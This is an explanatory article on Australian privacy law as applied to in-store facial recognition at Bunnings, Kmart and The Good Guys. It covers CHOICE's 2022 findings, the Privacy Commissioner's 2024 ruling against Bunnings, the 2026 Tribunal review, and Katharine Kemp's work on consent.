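# Katharine Kemp on facial recognition at Bunnings and Kmart and the privacy regulator's ruling

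## Who is Katharine Kemp, and what does Australian law require when a shop scans faces?

Katharine Kemp is an Australian legal scholar at UNSW Sydney who works on data privacy, consumer protection and competition law. In 2022, the consumer group CHOICE reported that the retail chains Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys appeared to be capturing customers' biometric data, measurements of the body that can identify a person, through facial recognition technology. This software turns an image of a face into measurements and compares them with stored ones to identify someone. The national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), ruled against Bunnings, a hardware chain, in 2024. In 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can review such rulings afresh, reversed the finding on consent and left the others in place.

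Kemp is an associate professor in UNSW's Faculty of Law & Justice, where she runs the data privacy law course and leads the Public Interest Law & Tech Initiative. According to her UNSW staff profile, *Associate Professor Katharine Kemp*, she earlier practised as a commercial lawyer and as a barrister in Melbourne, and consulted to South Africa's competition authority while living there. She is also a member of the Australian Competition Tribunal, which is not the body that heard the Bunnings appeal.

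Kemp's competition background shows in her writing on privacy. In *Concealed data practices and competition law*, Kemp (2020) argued that worsening privacy objectively harms consumers and also undermines competition. People often don't know how much data firms collect about them, or why. Kemp wrote that this is only partly due to apathy, because firms often understate and obscure what they do. Customers who can't see that one firm collects far more data than its rival can hardly choose the rival for that reason. In *A Rose by Any Other Unique Identifier*, Kemp (2022) examined one way firms obscure their practices, which is to say in a privacy policy that certain data is anonymous. This assurance may mean that the firm thinks privacy law doesn't apply to the data, and it may lead customers to believe that the data can't affect them.

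Her doubts about consent go back at least to 2017, when she and Ross Buckley published an article with "the Flawed Consent Model" in its subtitle. She later made submissions on three successive papers in the federal government's review of the Privacy Act. The last submission, in 2023, was titled *Ending the Fictions in Modern Data Practices*. According to UNSW, she thinks the law needs urgent reform and favours regulation based on whether data practices are "fair and reasonable". Under such a test, a firm would be judged on what it did, and not only on what the customer agreed to. These are general positions, and much of the work behind them concerns websites, apps and data brokers rather than cameras in shops.

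### One shopper, one camera

Bunnings ran its facial recognition system from November 2018 to November 2021 in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales, according to OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, a summary of the 2024 ruling. When a shopper entered one of those stores, the system took an image of their face from the existing CCTV cameras' footage of the entrance. It then converted the image into a vector set, a list of numbers describing the features of that face. Lawyers call this a biometric template, or "faceprint" in plainer language. Nobody could rebuild the original image from a Bunnings faceprint, but the system could still use it to recognise the same person again, as intended.

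The software next compared the shopper's faceprint with the enrolment database, which stored the faceprints of people Bunnings wanted to recognise. In its flow chart for customers, Bunnings describes them as people it had banned from a store, or who had stolen from it or abused its staff or customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the group slightly more widely in *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, saying that suspected conduct could be enough to put someone in the database. It adds that the database held a few hundred people and that the images came from Bunnings' CCTV and from state police.

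All of this happened in the working memory (RAM) of a local server. If the software found no match, it deleted the shopper's data, on average within 4.17 milliseconds according to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. If it found a match, it alerted a small group of trained loss prevention staff, who checked the result themselves. If they confirmed it, they could call the police, send a covert security guard or ring the store's managers to discuss what to do. Otherwise, nothing more happened.

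Bunnings' lawyer, Ruth Higgins, told the Tribunal that the matching process has five steps, none involving a human, according to Biometric Update's *Hitachi revealed as Bunnings facial recognition supplier at OAIC appeal hearing*. The manual check is consistent with this because it came after the software had finished.

A phone that unlocks by face compares whoever is holding it with a single faceprint that its owner chose to store. This is called one-to-one verification. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition guidance for Australia addresses privacy in retail environments* notes that OAIC distinguishes it from one-to-many identification, which Bunnings used. To find the few hundred people on its list, Bunnings' system had to make a faceprint of everyone who came in, likely hundreds of thousands of people by OAIC's estimate.

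One-to-many matching also makes errors more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the software confuses two strangers once in every million comparisons. A stranger who picks up someone else's phone then has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it on the first try. A shopper compared with 300 stored faceprints has about a one-in-3,300 chance of setting off a false alert on each visit, so 300,000 visits would produce about 90 false alerts. The real error rate may have been higher or lower, but the risk still grows with the number of faceprints compared, which is a good reason to have a person check every match.

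### Why the law treats a faceprint differently from a photograph

The Privacy Act 1988 covers facial recognition in Australia, which has no statute specifically about the technology. OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the regulator's current guide for shops, describes the Act as technology-neutral, meaning it neither bans facial recognition nor specifically permits it. Day to day, retailers must follow the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), a numbered list of rules on how organisations collect, use and explain their use of personal information.

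Australian law gives stronger protection to personal information that counts as "sensitive information". The definition includes biometric templates, as well as biometric information that is for use in automated verification or identification. KWM's *Privacy Annual Update 2024* (2024) explains how the Privacy Commissioner, who sits within OAIC, applied both parts to Bunnings. The faceprint is a biometric template. The camera image falls under the other part only because of how Bunnings intended to use it; a holiday photo of the same face would not be sensitive information merely because it shows a face. Bunnings argued that its images were raw "samples" outside the definition, but the Tribunal rejected the argument.

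The Commissioner, Carly Kind, explained the extra protection in OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*: "We can't change our face." A bank, by contrast, can replace a stolen card number.

The Tribunal held that RAM counts as a record and that no minimum time applies, rejecting Bunnings' argument that a shop can't really have "collected" something it deleted in four milliseconds. The argument had some basis in the statute. Under section 6, in AustLII's free online copy of the *Privacy Act 1988* (1988), an organisation collects personal information only if it does so "for inclusion in a record". On KWM's reading, the test was the purpose of the collection, not how long it lasted. It is hard to see how a matching system could work without collecting faces in this sense, since it has to hold a face to compare it.

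### Consent, and why a sign is not enough

Under APP 3.3, a shop may collect sensitive information only if the collection is reasonably necessary for one of its functions or activities and the individual consents. A shopper's consent therefore does not satisfy the rule if the collection is not reasonably necessary. The OAIC warns that a tool is not necessary just because it is available, affordable or convenient.

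The Act itself has little to say on what consent is. In section 6 it is simply "express consent or implied consent". The detail comes from OAIC, which looks for four elements:

- The person is adequately informed before agreeing.
- The person agrees voluntarily.
- The consent is current and specific.
- The person has the capacity to understand and communicate it.

A sign at the entrance saying that the store uses facial recognition to spot known offenders may satisfy the first element of consent for shoppers who read it. Many don't read signs, and some can't because they are young children or don't read English. Voluntariness is harder to establish. Walking in to buy paint is poor evidence that someone agreed to a biometric scan. The OAIC asks retailers whether a person who refuses can be served another way without being disadvantaged, and a shop that scans every face at its only entrance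 has no alternative to offer.

Notice and consent are legally separate, even though one sign may seem to cover both. A shop can give notice without any customer's cooperation, but only the customer can give consent. The regulator, the OAIC, takes the view that a sign alone will not generally show consent to facial recognition, and that organisations generally shouldn't rely on implied consent for sensitive information. The wording of the Act still leaves a retailer some room to argue for implied consent. The Bunnings appeal did not test that argument, because the parties agreed that getting consent from every customer was impracticable and argued about the exceptions instead.

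Consent can work where a business deals with each customer beforehand. A gym that signs up members, or a venue that takes bookings, could explain the system, ask for consent and record the answer. A shop that anyone can walk into mostly can't do this.

### What a shop must tell people, and what it must do behind the counter

APP 5.1 requires the shop to give notice whether it relies on consent or on an exception. At or before collection or, if that isn't practicable, as soon as practicable afterwards, the shop must take reasonable steps to make people aware of certain matters, including why it is collecting the information and what follows if it doesn't. OAIC wants the notice to state, at a minimum, that facial recognition is in use and why, so a general warning about surveillance isn't enough. The duty covers everyone the camera scans, including shoppers whose data is deleted within milliseconds,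 not only the few hundred people in the enrolment database.

A shop can put the essentials on a sign at the door and the rest in a factsheet that staff hand out on request.

APP 1.2 requires a retailer to take reasonable steps to set up internal practices, procedures and systems that ensure it complies with the rules. For facial recognition, the OAIC expects a privacy impact assessment before the cameras go live. This is a formal written study of how the project affects people's privacy and how to reduce the harm. The retailer should also decide who may use the system, how people are added to the database and how staff handle a false match. A chain can assess several stores together if they are substantially similar, but it should record why it thinks they are.

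APP 1.3 also requires the company to have a clear and current privacy policy, and OAIC says the policy must refer specifically to facial recognition, not just video surveillance. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also include information about computer programs that make, or substantially contribute to, decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. Whether removing someone from a hardware store because of a face match is significant enough will depend on the case. OAIC suggests looking at whether the system limits access to premises or to essential goods and services.

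### The exceptions retailers rely on

A shop that can't get consent needs an exception. One exception covers collection that a law requires or authorises. In South Australia, for example, venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must use facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling. In the OAIC's view, a general duty to keep barred gamblers away from the machines would not be enough unless the law expressly covered the technology or directly entailed its use.

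Bunnings relied on the "permitted general situations" in section 16A of the *Privacy Act 1988* (AustLII). There are seven, and the first two are the ones that matter to shops.

Item 1 applies only if it is "unreasonable or impracticable to obtain the individual's consent" and the organisation reasonably believes that the collection is "necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat" to anyone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety.

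Item 2 covers suspected wrongdoing. The organisation must have "reason to suspect that unlawful activity, or misconduct of a serious nature" connected with its functions or activities "has been, is being or may be engaged in". It must also reasonably believe that the collection is necessary for it "to take appropriate action in relation to the matter".

Item 2 looks the easier of the two to satisfy. It has no condition about the difficulty of getting consent, and Pinsent Masons report that the Tribunal considered "reason to suspect" a relatively low bar. On a plain reading, "of a serious nature" applies to misconduct and not to unlawful activity, so the theft of a packet of screws might satisfy the first half. The second half is harder to satisfy, because OAIC accepts that scanning every customer can be appropriate action only against very serious unlawful activity, such as repeated theft,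 violence and abuse.

Much then depends on the word "necessary", which the Act doesn't define. OAIC interprets it in its guidelines as more than helpful but less than indispensable. The retailer has to show that it believed on reasonable grounds that scanning was necessary, not that it actually was. OAIC and the Tribunal both judge those grounds by asking whether the system suits the problem, whether less intrusive measures were available, and whether the benefit is proportionate to the loss of privacy for everybody scanned. Careful people could answer those questions differently about the same store, as the Commissioner and the Tribunal did in the Bunnings case. A retailer that meets this test is exempt only from the need for consent, and must still tell customers about the scan.

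## What did CHOICE find in 2022, and had shoppers consented?

CHOICE is a non-profit consumer group funded by its members. In April 2022 it began investigating which big Australian retailers scanned their customers' faces. CHOICE published the results on 15 June in *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* (2022). Nine days later CHOICE sent the regulator a complaint, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys’ use of facial recognition technology* (2022), with its evidence attached.

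CHOICE's staff asked 25 leading retailers whether they used facial recognition, read their online privacy policies and visited some of the stores. Three chains appeared to be capturing biometric data: Bunnings, the discount department store Kmart, and the appliance and electronics retailer The Good Guys.

Of the three, only Bunnings answered CHOICE's questions, confirming that it used facial recognition. Kmart and The Good Guys didn't reply, so CHOICE relied mainly on their privacy policies. Both companies later confirmed in public statements that they were running trials. CHOICE could still have missed a retailer that ignored the questions and left facial recognition out of its policy. Woolworths, Coles, Aldi and 14 other major retailers said they weren't using the technology, according to iTnews' *Bunnings, Kmart hit pause on in-store facial recognition*.

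The Good Guys' trial covered two Melbourne stores. Kmart spoke of "a small number of stores", and OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025) later put the number at 28. With the 63 Bunnings stores, the total was 93. Kmart's "trial" had been running since June 2020, almost two years before CHOICE wrote about it.

### What the signs and policies told shoppers

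At the Kmart in Marrickville, Sydney, the sign read: "This store has 24 hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." Byteside's *Bunnings Kmart and The Good Guys facial recognition in store* (2022) describes a Kmart conditions-of-entry notice in a corner of the entrance that mentions facial recognition in its last three words, after the fine print about bag checks and CCTV. CHOICE called the signs at Kmart and Bunnings small and inconspicuous. It published photographs of them but no measurements.

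A shopper who read the Marrickville line would have learned that the store used facial recognition, but not why. In its current guidance, the OAIC asks stores to disclose both. The wording also made the technology sound like a feature of ordinary CCTV. Staff may look at CCTV footage after something goes wrong, but facial recognition measures people's faces as they arrive.

Each chain's privacy policy mentioned the technology twice. Bunnings and Kmart, which Wesfarmers owns, said in nearly the same words that they might collect "images from facial recognition software" and use them "for loss prevention or store safety purposes". Neither passage mentioned faceprints. CHOICE's consumer data advocate, Kate Bower, pointed out that probably nobody reads a privacy policy before walking into a shop.

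The Good Guys' policy was more detailed and more worrying. It allowed the company to track a person through the store and keep the images to identify them on later visits. The purposes included "managing/improving customer experience". Yet the company said publicly that it used the technology solely for loss prevention and safety. The lawyers may have drafted the policy to allow more than the trial involved, but a customer could hardly give specific consent to a use that the company described in two different ways. The Good Guys' terms already went well beyond security, and Mark Andrejevic, a professor of media studies at Monash University, warned CHOICE that stores might later change their terms to allow marketing.

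### How much the survey proves

CHOICE also surveyed 1,034 Australian households between 22 March and 7 April 2022, before the stores' use of facial recognition became news. It set quotas for age, gender and location so that the sample would resemble the Australian population.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Didn't know retailers were using facial recognition | 76% |
| Thought shops should have to tell customers before they enter | 83% |
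| Worried about secure storage of faceprints | 78% |
| Worried about profiles made for marketing or profit | 75% |
| Worried about profiles that could harm them | 65% |

With a simple random sample of this size, the 76% figure would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A quota sample doesn't strictly have one, but sampling error is unlikely to change the overall finding.

When CHOICE asked which retailers used facial recognition, 8% of respondents picked Bunnings, 7% Kmart and 6% The Good Guys. Some of those people were probably guessing. Respondents who suspected a retailer of using it named Coles and Woolworths most often, but they were wrong.

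CHOICE cited these numbers in its complaint as evidence that the signs had failed, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The survey covered the whole country, while the technology had been in at most 93 stores, and Bunnings had used it only in Victoria and New South Wales. Many respondents had probably never passed one of the signs, so their answers are little guide to whether people who did pass one noticed it. Interviewing customers as they left a store with a sign would have been a much better test. The survey does show that a retailer couldn't assume shoppers already knew about face scanning when they arrived, which made it harder for a sign to inform them.

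Public awareness had risen from 24% to 53% by January 2023, according to CHOICE's *Bunnings breached Privacy Act with facial recognition use* (2024). News coverage is the most likely reason, since all three chains had stopped using the technology by then.

The survey also doesn't establish whether people would accept face scanning for a good enough reason. Someone can want a shop to disclose the practice and still support it, and the published figures don't show how people would weigh their privacy against protecting staff from violence.

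### Kemp's work and the 2022 findings

No 2022 comment by Kemp on CHOICE's findings has been found. On 16 June, the day after CHOICE published them, she was due to present a paper on online tracking at the National Consumer Congress, run by Australia's competition and consumer regulator. UNSW lists the paper as *How to Track Consumers Who Don't Want to be Tracked*.

Kemp argued in 2020 that customers can't favour firms with better privacy practices if they can't see what each firm does. The survey fits that argument. A shopper who wanted to avoid face scanning, and who shared the common suspicion of Coles and Woolworths, would have avoided those stores and perhaps gone to Kmart instead.

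Kemp's CHOICE article *Why we need to enforce existing laws against 'data enrichment'* discusses a different practice, in which companies get extra information about their customers from data brokers, loyalty schemes and other retailers. She argued that much of this is already illegal and that regulators should enforce the law. CHOICE took a similar approach to face scanning when it asked the regulator to apply the existing Privacy Act.

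### Does walking in count as consent?

CHOICE argued first that nobody had given express consent. The shops hadn't asked customers to say yes, sign anything or press a button. This seems clearly right, and nothing in the retailers' statements contradicts it.

That left implied consent, on which CHOICE had a recent precedent. In 2021 the regulator had ruled against 7-Eleven, a convenience store chain that collected faceprints as part of a system for understanding and improving customers' in-store experience. 7-Eleven had put up notices outside its shops and argued that anyone who objected could stay out. The regulator rejected this argument, finding that an organisation can't infer consent if it is ambiguous or if there is reasonable doubt about what the person intended.

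A shop can't tell who has consented to a face scan from the fact that they walked in. Suppose 100 people walk past the Kmart sign into the store, and ten of them read it. Some of the ten may be happy with the scan, some may dislike it but need school shoes, and some may not have understood the sign. The other 90 don't know there is anything to agree to.

Customers can refuse a bag check more easily than a face scan, though a retailer might argue that both are ordinary conditions of entry that customers accept by walking in. In a bag check, a person asks to look in the bag, so the customer knows about it and can refuse and leave. A face scan needs no cooperation, and a camera covering the entrance may have captured a shopper's face before they finish reading the sign.

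CHOICE also argued in its complaint that customers' consent wasn't voluntary, because they had no way to shop in the stores without being scanned, and it doubted that children could consent at all. The first argument is a little overstated, because people can buy a hammer elsewhere. However, that is only a real option for someone who knows about the scan, and it still means giving up the shop.

Three digital rights groups made their own complaint that month. In *Privacy Complaint re Bunnings etc*, Warren, O’Shea and Vaile (2022) urged the regulator to seek financial penalties, so that other companies would have a reason not to ignore privacy law. Justin Warren then chaired one of the groups, Electronic Frontiers Australia. In *EFA complains to OAIC about retailers use of facial surveillance*, that group argued that even customers who noticed and read a sign like Kmart's wouldn't be adequately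 informed. The sign left out matters that the law expects a notice to cover, such as whether the company is likely to send the information overseas.

Warren had also asked Bunnings why it believed the public had given informed consent. According to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Australian retailers using face surveillance*, the company replied a day later, answered none of the questions and complained about the accuracy of the media reports.

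In their public statements, the retailers also avoided the word "consent" and claimed only to notify customers. Kmart said, "We make our customers aware of facial recognition", and Bunnings and The Good Guys said they let customers know.

The evidence from 2022 indicates that shoppers hadn't consented. In 2024, the Privacy Commissioner reached the same conclusion about Bunnings and also found that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to notify people, according to the OAIC's announcement.

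### The retailers' better argument

The retailers had a stronger case on safety. Bunnings' chief operating officer, Simon McDowell, said that staff had faced more "challenging interactions" in recent years and that the technology helped prevent repeat abuse. In later comments reported by CHOICE, managing director Mike Schneider said that Bunnings bans customers who pull weapons or throw punches, but "a ban isn't effective if it's hard to enforce."

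This argument can't establish that anyone agreed to the scan, but it might show that Bunnings didn't need consent, because the Act has exceptions for serious threats and suspected wrongdoing.

In its complaint, CHOICE argued that general claims about loss prevention and store safety didn't describe a situation serious, immediate or targeted enough to make scanning everyone "necessary". It also argued that less invasive technology, such as ordinary CCTV, would achieve the same goals.

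The CCTV argument is the weakest part of the complaint. Somebody has to be watching the camera and remember a banned customer's face, which is hard across dozens of stores and hundreds of banned people. CHOICE didn't show that CCTV works as well as facial recognition for spotting them. The 7-Eleven precedent is strong on consent but weak on necessity, since improving the customer experience is a far less pressing aim than preventing assaults. In 2026 the Tribunal accepted that the exception covered Bunnings because of the serious threats to its staff and customers, according to National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026).

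Kmart had a harder case to make because it described its purposes as safety and loss prevention, "such as reducing refund fraud". Refund fraud costs a shop money but doesn't injure staff, so a retailer can't simply use the argument about violence to justify scanning everyone for it.

Bunnings said that "images of children are never enrolled", but this meant only that it didn't put children in the enrolment database. A child who walked in would still have had their face scanned and compared with the database. Bunnings also claimed that it didn't "collect" personal information, on the grounds that it didn't retain it. CHOICE pointed out that the company's own privacy policy listed images from facial recognition software among the information it might collect.

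Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, raised a broader objection that better signs wouldn't address. He told CHOICE that even perfectly accurate facial recognition would take Australia into "the realm of mass surveillance".

### The complaint and the pauses

In its complaint of 24 June, CHOICE asked the regulator to investigate all three chains on its own initiative. It alleged that they had breached the rules on privacy policies, notice, necessity and consent, and that their collection was unfair because the scanning was unreasonably intrusive and covert. "Covert" is too strong, because the shops had put up signs, even if the signs were bad.

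The Good Guys paused its trial on 28 June while it waited for clarification from the regulator. Kmart and Bunnings at first refused to do the same, as The New Daily's *Kmart, Bunnings stick with in-store facial recognition despite probe* (2022) reported the next day.

On 12 July CHOICE reported that the OAIC had opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart. The OAIC later said that Kmart's system stopped on 15 July. Kmart gave the investigation as its reason, but still maintained that using the technology to prevent crime was legitimate.

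Bunnings had already switched its system off earlier in 2022, ahead of a change of platform, according to InDaily Queensland's *Can't place the face* (2022), published on 25 July. It had now told the regulator that it wouldn't turn the system back on for the time being. According to the OAIC's ruling, Bunnings stopped using the system even earlier, in November 2021. If that date is right, Bunnings wasn't scanning anyone when CHOICE began its investigation, although McDowell's statements in June 2022 described the technology as in use. So in July 2022 Bunnings gave up only its plan to turn the system back on, and it has since revived that plan. Face scanning is due to return to its stores from February 2027, starting in South Australia, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026).

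## Why did the regulator rule against Bunnings in 2024, and what survived the appeal?

Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against Bunnings on 29 October 2024, more than two years after the investigation began, and published her determination on 19 November. She found four breaches of the Australian Privacy Principles. Bunnings asked the Tribunal to review the decision. In February 2026 the Tribunal set aside the finding that Bunnings had needed its customers' consent but left the other three findings in place.

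The determination covered 6 November 2018 to 30 November 2021. *Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology found to breach the Privacy Act*, from the law firm Gadens, gives the number of stores as 62, while the OAIC gives it as 63. The trial store probably explains the difference. Cooper (2026) reported in *Ruling Made in Bunnings' Three-Year Fight to Use AI for Facial Recognition*, for ABC News, that Bunnings tried the system in one store for two months and then extended it to 62 others.

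### The breaches and the orders

The finding that mattered most to retailers was that Bunnings had breached APP 3.3 by collecting sensitive information without consent. Kind decided that no exception applied. She also found that Bunnings had breached APP 5.1 by not taking reasonable steps to tell shoppers that it was collecting their information, or why. Its privacy policies breached APP 1.3 by leaving out what kinds of personal information it collected and held, and how. Under APP 1.2, she found that the company lacked the practices, procedures and systems it needed to comply with the rules. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists details including unclear and sometimes missing signs, and a lack of relevant staff training.

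Kind ordered Bunnings to publish a statement about its conduct within 30 days and, after one year, to destroy any information it still held from the system. The system had already deleted the faces that didn't match, so the destruction order presumably concerned the people in the enrolment database. According to OAIC's summary, she also ordered the company not to repeat or continue the acts and practices that had interfered with people's privacy. A system that complied with the Act would not have breached this order, although iTnews' *Bunnings breached Australian privacy laws with facial recognition tech* described it as an order not to use the technology again.

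According to MinterEllison's *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*, Bunnings received no fine.

### Why four milliseconds was long enough

In a blog post published with the determination, Kind wrote that holding someone's biometric information for "mere milliseconds" still amounts to collecting it. She noted that in that time the software may wrongly match a person with someone in the enrolment database, and the shop may then throw that person out or call the police. Fast deletion doesn't help anyone wrongly matched, because the system deletes only the faces it fails to match.

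The opposite rule would also be worrying, because if a brief scan weren't collection, the duty to notify people wouldn't apply to it either, and a shop could scan every customer without telling anyone.

In a related argument, Bunnings told the Tribunal that the software produced only a vector, or faceprint, and didn't store the facial image from the CCTV. According to *Bunnings v OAIC*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Tribunal answered that the cameras and software were operating together, and that making a vector from a face is itself a form of collection. This seems right, since it would be odd for the law to protect the image but not the vector that the system used to recognise people. The firm thinks the same reasoning applies to AI developers who derive personal information from other data without saving a copy.

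### Why Kind rejected the exceptions

Bunnings did not need consent if it reasonably believed scanning was necessary to deal with a serious threat or suspected wrongdoing. Kind accepted that Bunnings' efforts were "well-intentioned" and that the technology might help against crime and violence. But she rejected both exceptions after considering how well the technology suited the problem, what else Bunnings could have done and whether the benefits outweighed the intrusion.

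Kind's main point on suitability was that the system was designed to find repeat offenders. It could do nothing about first-time thieves or customers with no history who lost their temper at the returns desk, so she found it relevant to only a small portion of the security threats Bunnings faced. She also noted that facial recognition often produces false matches and that people can defeat it with a face mask or balaclava.

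The balaclava point doesn't prove much. Many locks are worth having even though a skilled burglar can pick them, and staff would probably notice a customer in a balaclava. The point about first-time offenders is better, but its importance depends on how much of the trouble comes from people the shop already knows.

Kind called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" and said it wasn't justifiable merely because it was helpful or convenient. Retailers should ask whether something less intrusive would achieve the same result. This is a fair question, but the same result can be hard for the alternatives to achieve, since a guard who has never seen a banned customer can't recognise them at the door.

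Kind's proportionality argument rested largely on how many people were scanned compared with how many were sought. Bunnings likely scanned hundreds of thousands of people to look for a few hundred, or very roughly a thousand shoppers for every person in the database. Nearly all the shoppers had done nothing to attract attention, and they didn't know about the scan. Kind treated this secrecy as part of the harm because it kept people from deciding whether to shop somewhere else.

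She also cited public opinion, writing that only 3% of Australians think it fair and reasonable for retailers to require biometric information from people using their services. But being required to hand over biometrics to get a service sounds rather different from a security scan at the door, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned assaults on staff.

### Bunnings' answer about violence

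Bunnings (2024) announced on the day of publication that it would seek review. In the statement, reproduced in 10 Play's *Statement From Bunnings Managing Director Regard Privacy Law Breach*, managing director Mike Schneider said that staff, customers and suppliers faced increasing violent and organised crime from "a small number of known and repeat offenders". The company also released a video compilation of attacks on its staff.

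Cooper reported Schneider's figure that repeat offenders caused about 70% of incidents in Bunnings stores. That seems hard to reconcile with Kind's finding that the system was relevant to only a small portion of the threats.

The two claims may be about different things. Suppose a store has 100 incidents in a year, and 20 people who are new to the store cause 70 of them. The system can't prevent the first incident by each of the 20, because they aren't in the database yet. That leaves 50 it might prevent, and the real number would be lower because staff won't identify every offender and the software won't recognise every face. Even 30 or 40 would be a lot, so if Bunnings' figure is right, "a small portion" looks too harsh. But the figure is the company's own, and it describes who caused the incidents rather than how many the cameras stopped.

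Schneider also said that "customer privacy was not at risk", because Bunnings had never used the data for marketing or to track customers' behaviour, according to BusinessWorld's *Australian hardware chain Bunnings breached privacy with facial recognition tool, regulator says*. This argument is weaker, because not using the data for marketing is good but doesn't protect a shopper whom the system mistakes for a thief.

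### What the Tribunal saw differently

The Tribunal heard the case in October 2025 and gave its decision on 4 February 2026. It considered the matter afresh, so it could reach its own view of the evidence without first finding a mistake in Kind's reasoning.

| Rule | Commissioner, 2024 | Tribunal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| APP 3.3, consent to collect sensitive information | Breach | Set aside, because an exception applied |
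| APP 5.1, notice to customers | Breach | Affirmed |
| APP 1.2, practices, procedures and systems | Breach | Affirmed |
| APP 1.3, privacy policy | Breach | Affirmed |

According to Bright Law's *Case note*, the Tribunal accepted the exception for suspected unlawful activity. Some summaries instead give the impression that Bunnings won on the separate exception for serious threats to safety, perhaps because much of the evidence was about violence.

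The Tribunal affirmed Kind's framework but disagreed with her about the facts, according to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, an article in a law society journal. The Tribunal asked the same questions about suitability, alternatives and proportionality, but reached different conclusions.

Much of the disagreement is about which problem the cameras were supposed to solve. Squire Patton Boggs report that the Tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrow account of the unlawful activity, which covered only repeat retail crime, while the OAIC had interpreted it much more broadly. A system that recognises a few hundred known people looks like a good solution if the problem is those people coming back, but a poor one if it is the full range of problems a hardware store might face.

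The narrow account seems fairer to Bunnings, because it judges the technology only against the problem it was meant to solve. But it also makes the suitability test easier to pass, because a retailer can define its problem as whatever its chosen technology solves. The proportionality test then matters more, because solving a narrower problem brings a smaller benefit, and that benefit has to justify scanning everyone.

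The Tribunal was also less strict than OAIC about what counts as a reasonable belief. It found it "reasonably open" to Bunnings to believe that it had a problem with repeat offenders which facial recognition could address. Squire Patton Boggs argues that OAIC had in effect asked for proof, and had concentrated on outliers such as balaclavas instead of Bunnings' evidence that the system had prevented repeat offending. The firm advises businesses, and "in effect asked for proof" may be a little unfair to Kind. Still, the test in the Act is what the organisation reasonably believed, and the Tribunal's approach is closer to that wording. Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act* points out that Bunnings did not have to show that facial recognition was the only option, though its belief needed objective support.

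Some of that support came from store managers. Shawn Adam, the manager at Box Hill, described threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days on average, which left staff visibly shaken, according to Briefly's *Bunnings given green light to use facial recognition tech on customers*. The Tribunal also gave weight to distinctive features of hardware stores, which are very large, have several entrances and exits, let people drive vehicles inside, and stock potential weapons "such as an axe, a screwdriver or a drill".

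This is good evidence that Bunnings had a serious problem, but weaker evidence that facial recognition reduced it, because a manager's account of frightening customers can't establish that. A much better test would compare incidents in stores with and without the system, before and after its introduction. The Tribunal could accept less evidence because the law required a reasonable belief, not proven results.

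The Tribunal agreed with Kind that the technology involves "a significant intrusion", but the system's design persuaded it that the intrusion was proportionate. The system permanently deleted the sensitive information it collected from unmatched shoppers and was less exposed to cyber-attack. The Tribunal concluded that Bunnings could use it "for the limited purpose of combatting very significant retail crime" and protecting people in its stores.

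Holding a scan for only four milliseconds did not take Bunnings outside the Privacy Act, but it helped the company win on the exception. Such a short scan can still be a collection, but a less harmful one. Quick deletion did little for the people in the enrolment database, however. Cooper reported that Bunnings kept their images on a central server in Sydney, with copies on the stores' local servers. The list included people whom Bunnings only suspected of an offence.

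### The breaches that stood

Bunnings had told customers about the cameras with slimline notices at the entrance and a single poster inside, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The Tribunal decided this wasn't enough in stores of that size. It also found that the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment that considered privacy, the OAIC announced on the day of the decision.

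The Tribunal affirmed that Bunnings had broken three rules, but news coverage tended to play this down. Cooper reported that Bunnings had won its fight and that it "could have done more" to notify people. Schneider was more direct about the breaches than some of the headlines. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reported that he welcomed the decision but accepted that "we didn't get everything right", including on signs, processes and the privacy policy.

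Squire Patton Boggs argue that these should be the easiest breaches for an organisation to fix, and that the OAIC was right only on uncontroversial points. A bigger sign costs very little, but Bunnings ran the system for three years without adequate ones, and the shoppers it scanned can't now go back and choose a different shop. It is uncomfortable that the Tribunal found the scanning proportionate even though it also found that Bunnings hadn't properly told people about it. Kind had counted the secrecy against Bunnings when she weighed the benefits against the intrusion, which seems the better approach, because a scan that people don't know about is harder to avoid.

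In March 2026, Kind wrote in a post for the OAIC that she had not filed an appeal. She didn't explain why, but appeals from the Tribunal to the Federal Court are limited to questions of law. Since the Tribunal had kept her legal framework and disagreed with her on the facts, she may have had little to appeal. She told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

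Gary Mortimer, a professor of retail and consumer behaviour at the Queensland University of Technology, expects other retailers to follow Bunnings. He told Cooper that such technology "will become commonplace", citing AI that detects someone loitering near a toilet or putting a product in their pocket. Those systems detect behaviour and may not need to identify anyone. The Tribunal, however, approved a system that looked for particular people. It did so partly because of the violence in Bunnings' stores, so a retailer with less violence would have to make its own case.

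### Kmart and refund fraud

Kmart, for example, has a different case to make from Bunnings. On 26 August 2025, while the Bunnings review was still under way, Kind determined that Kmart had also breached the Privacy Act. According to Jones, Lane and Rajagopalan (2025), she found that Kmart had collected biometric data without consent during its two-year trial in 28 stores and hadn't given adequate notice.

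Kmart used facial recognition to detect and prevent refund fraud, as Sivell and Grassi (2025) explain in *From cameras to compliance*. In *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*, Kind contrasted this purpose with Bunnings' concern for the security of staff and customers. She also denied that her two determinations amounted to a ban on the technology.

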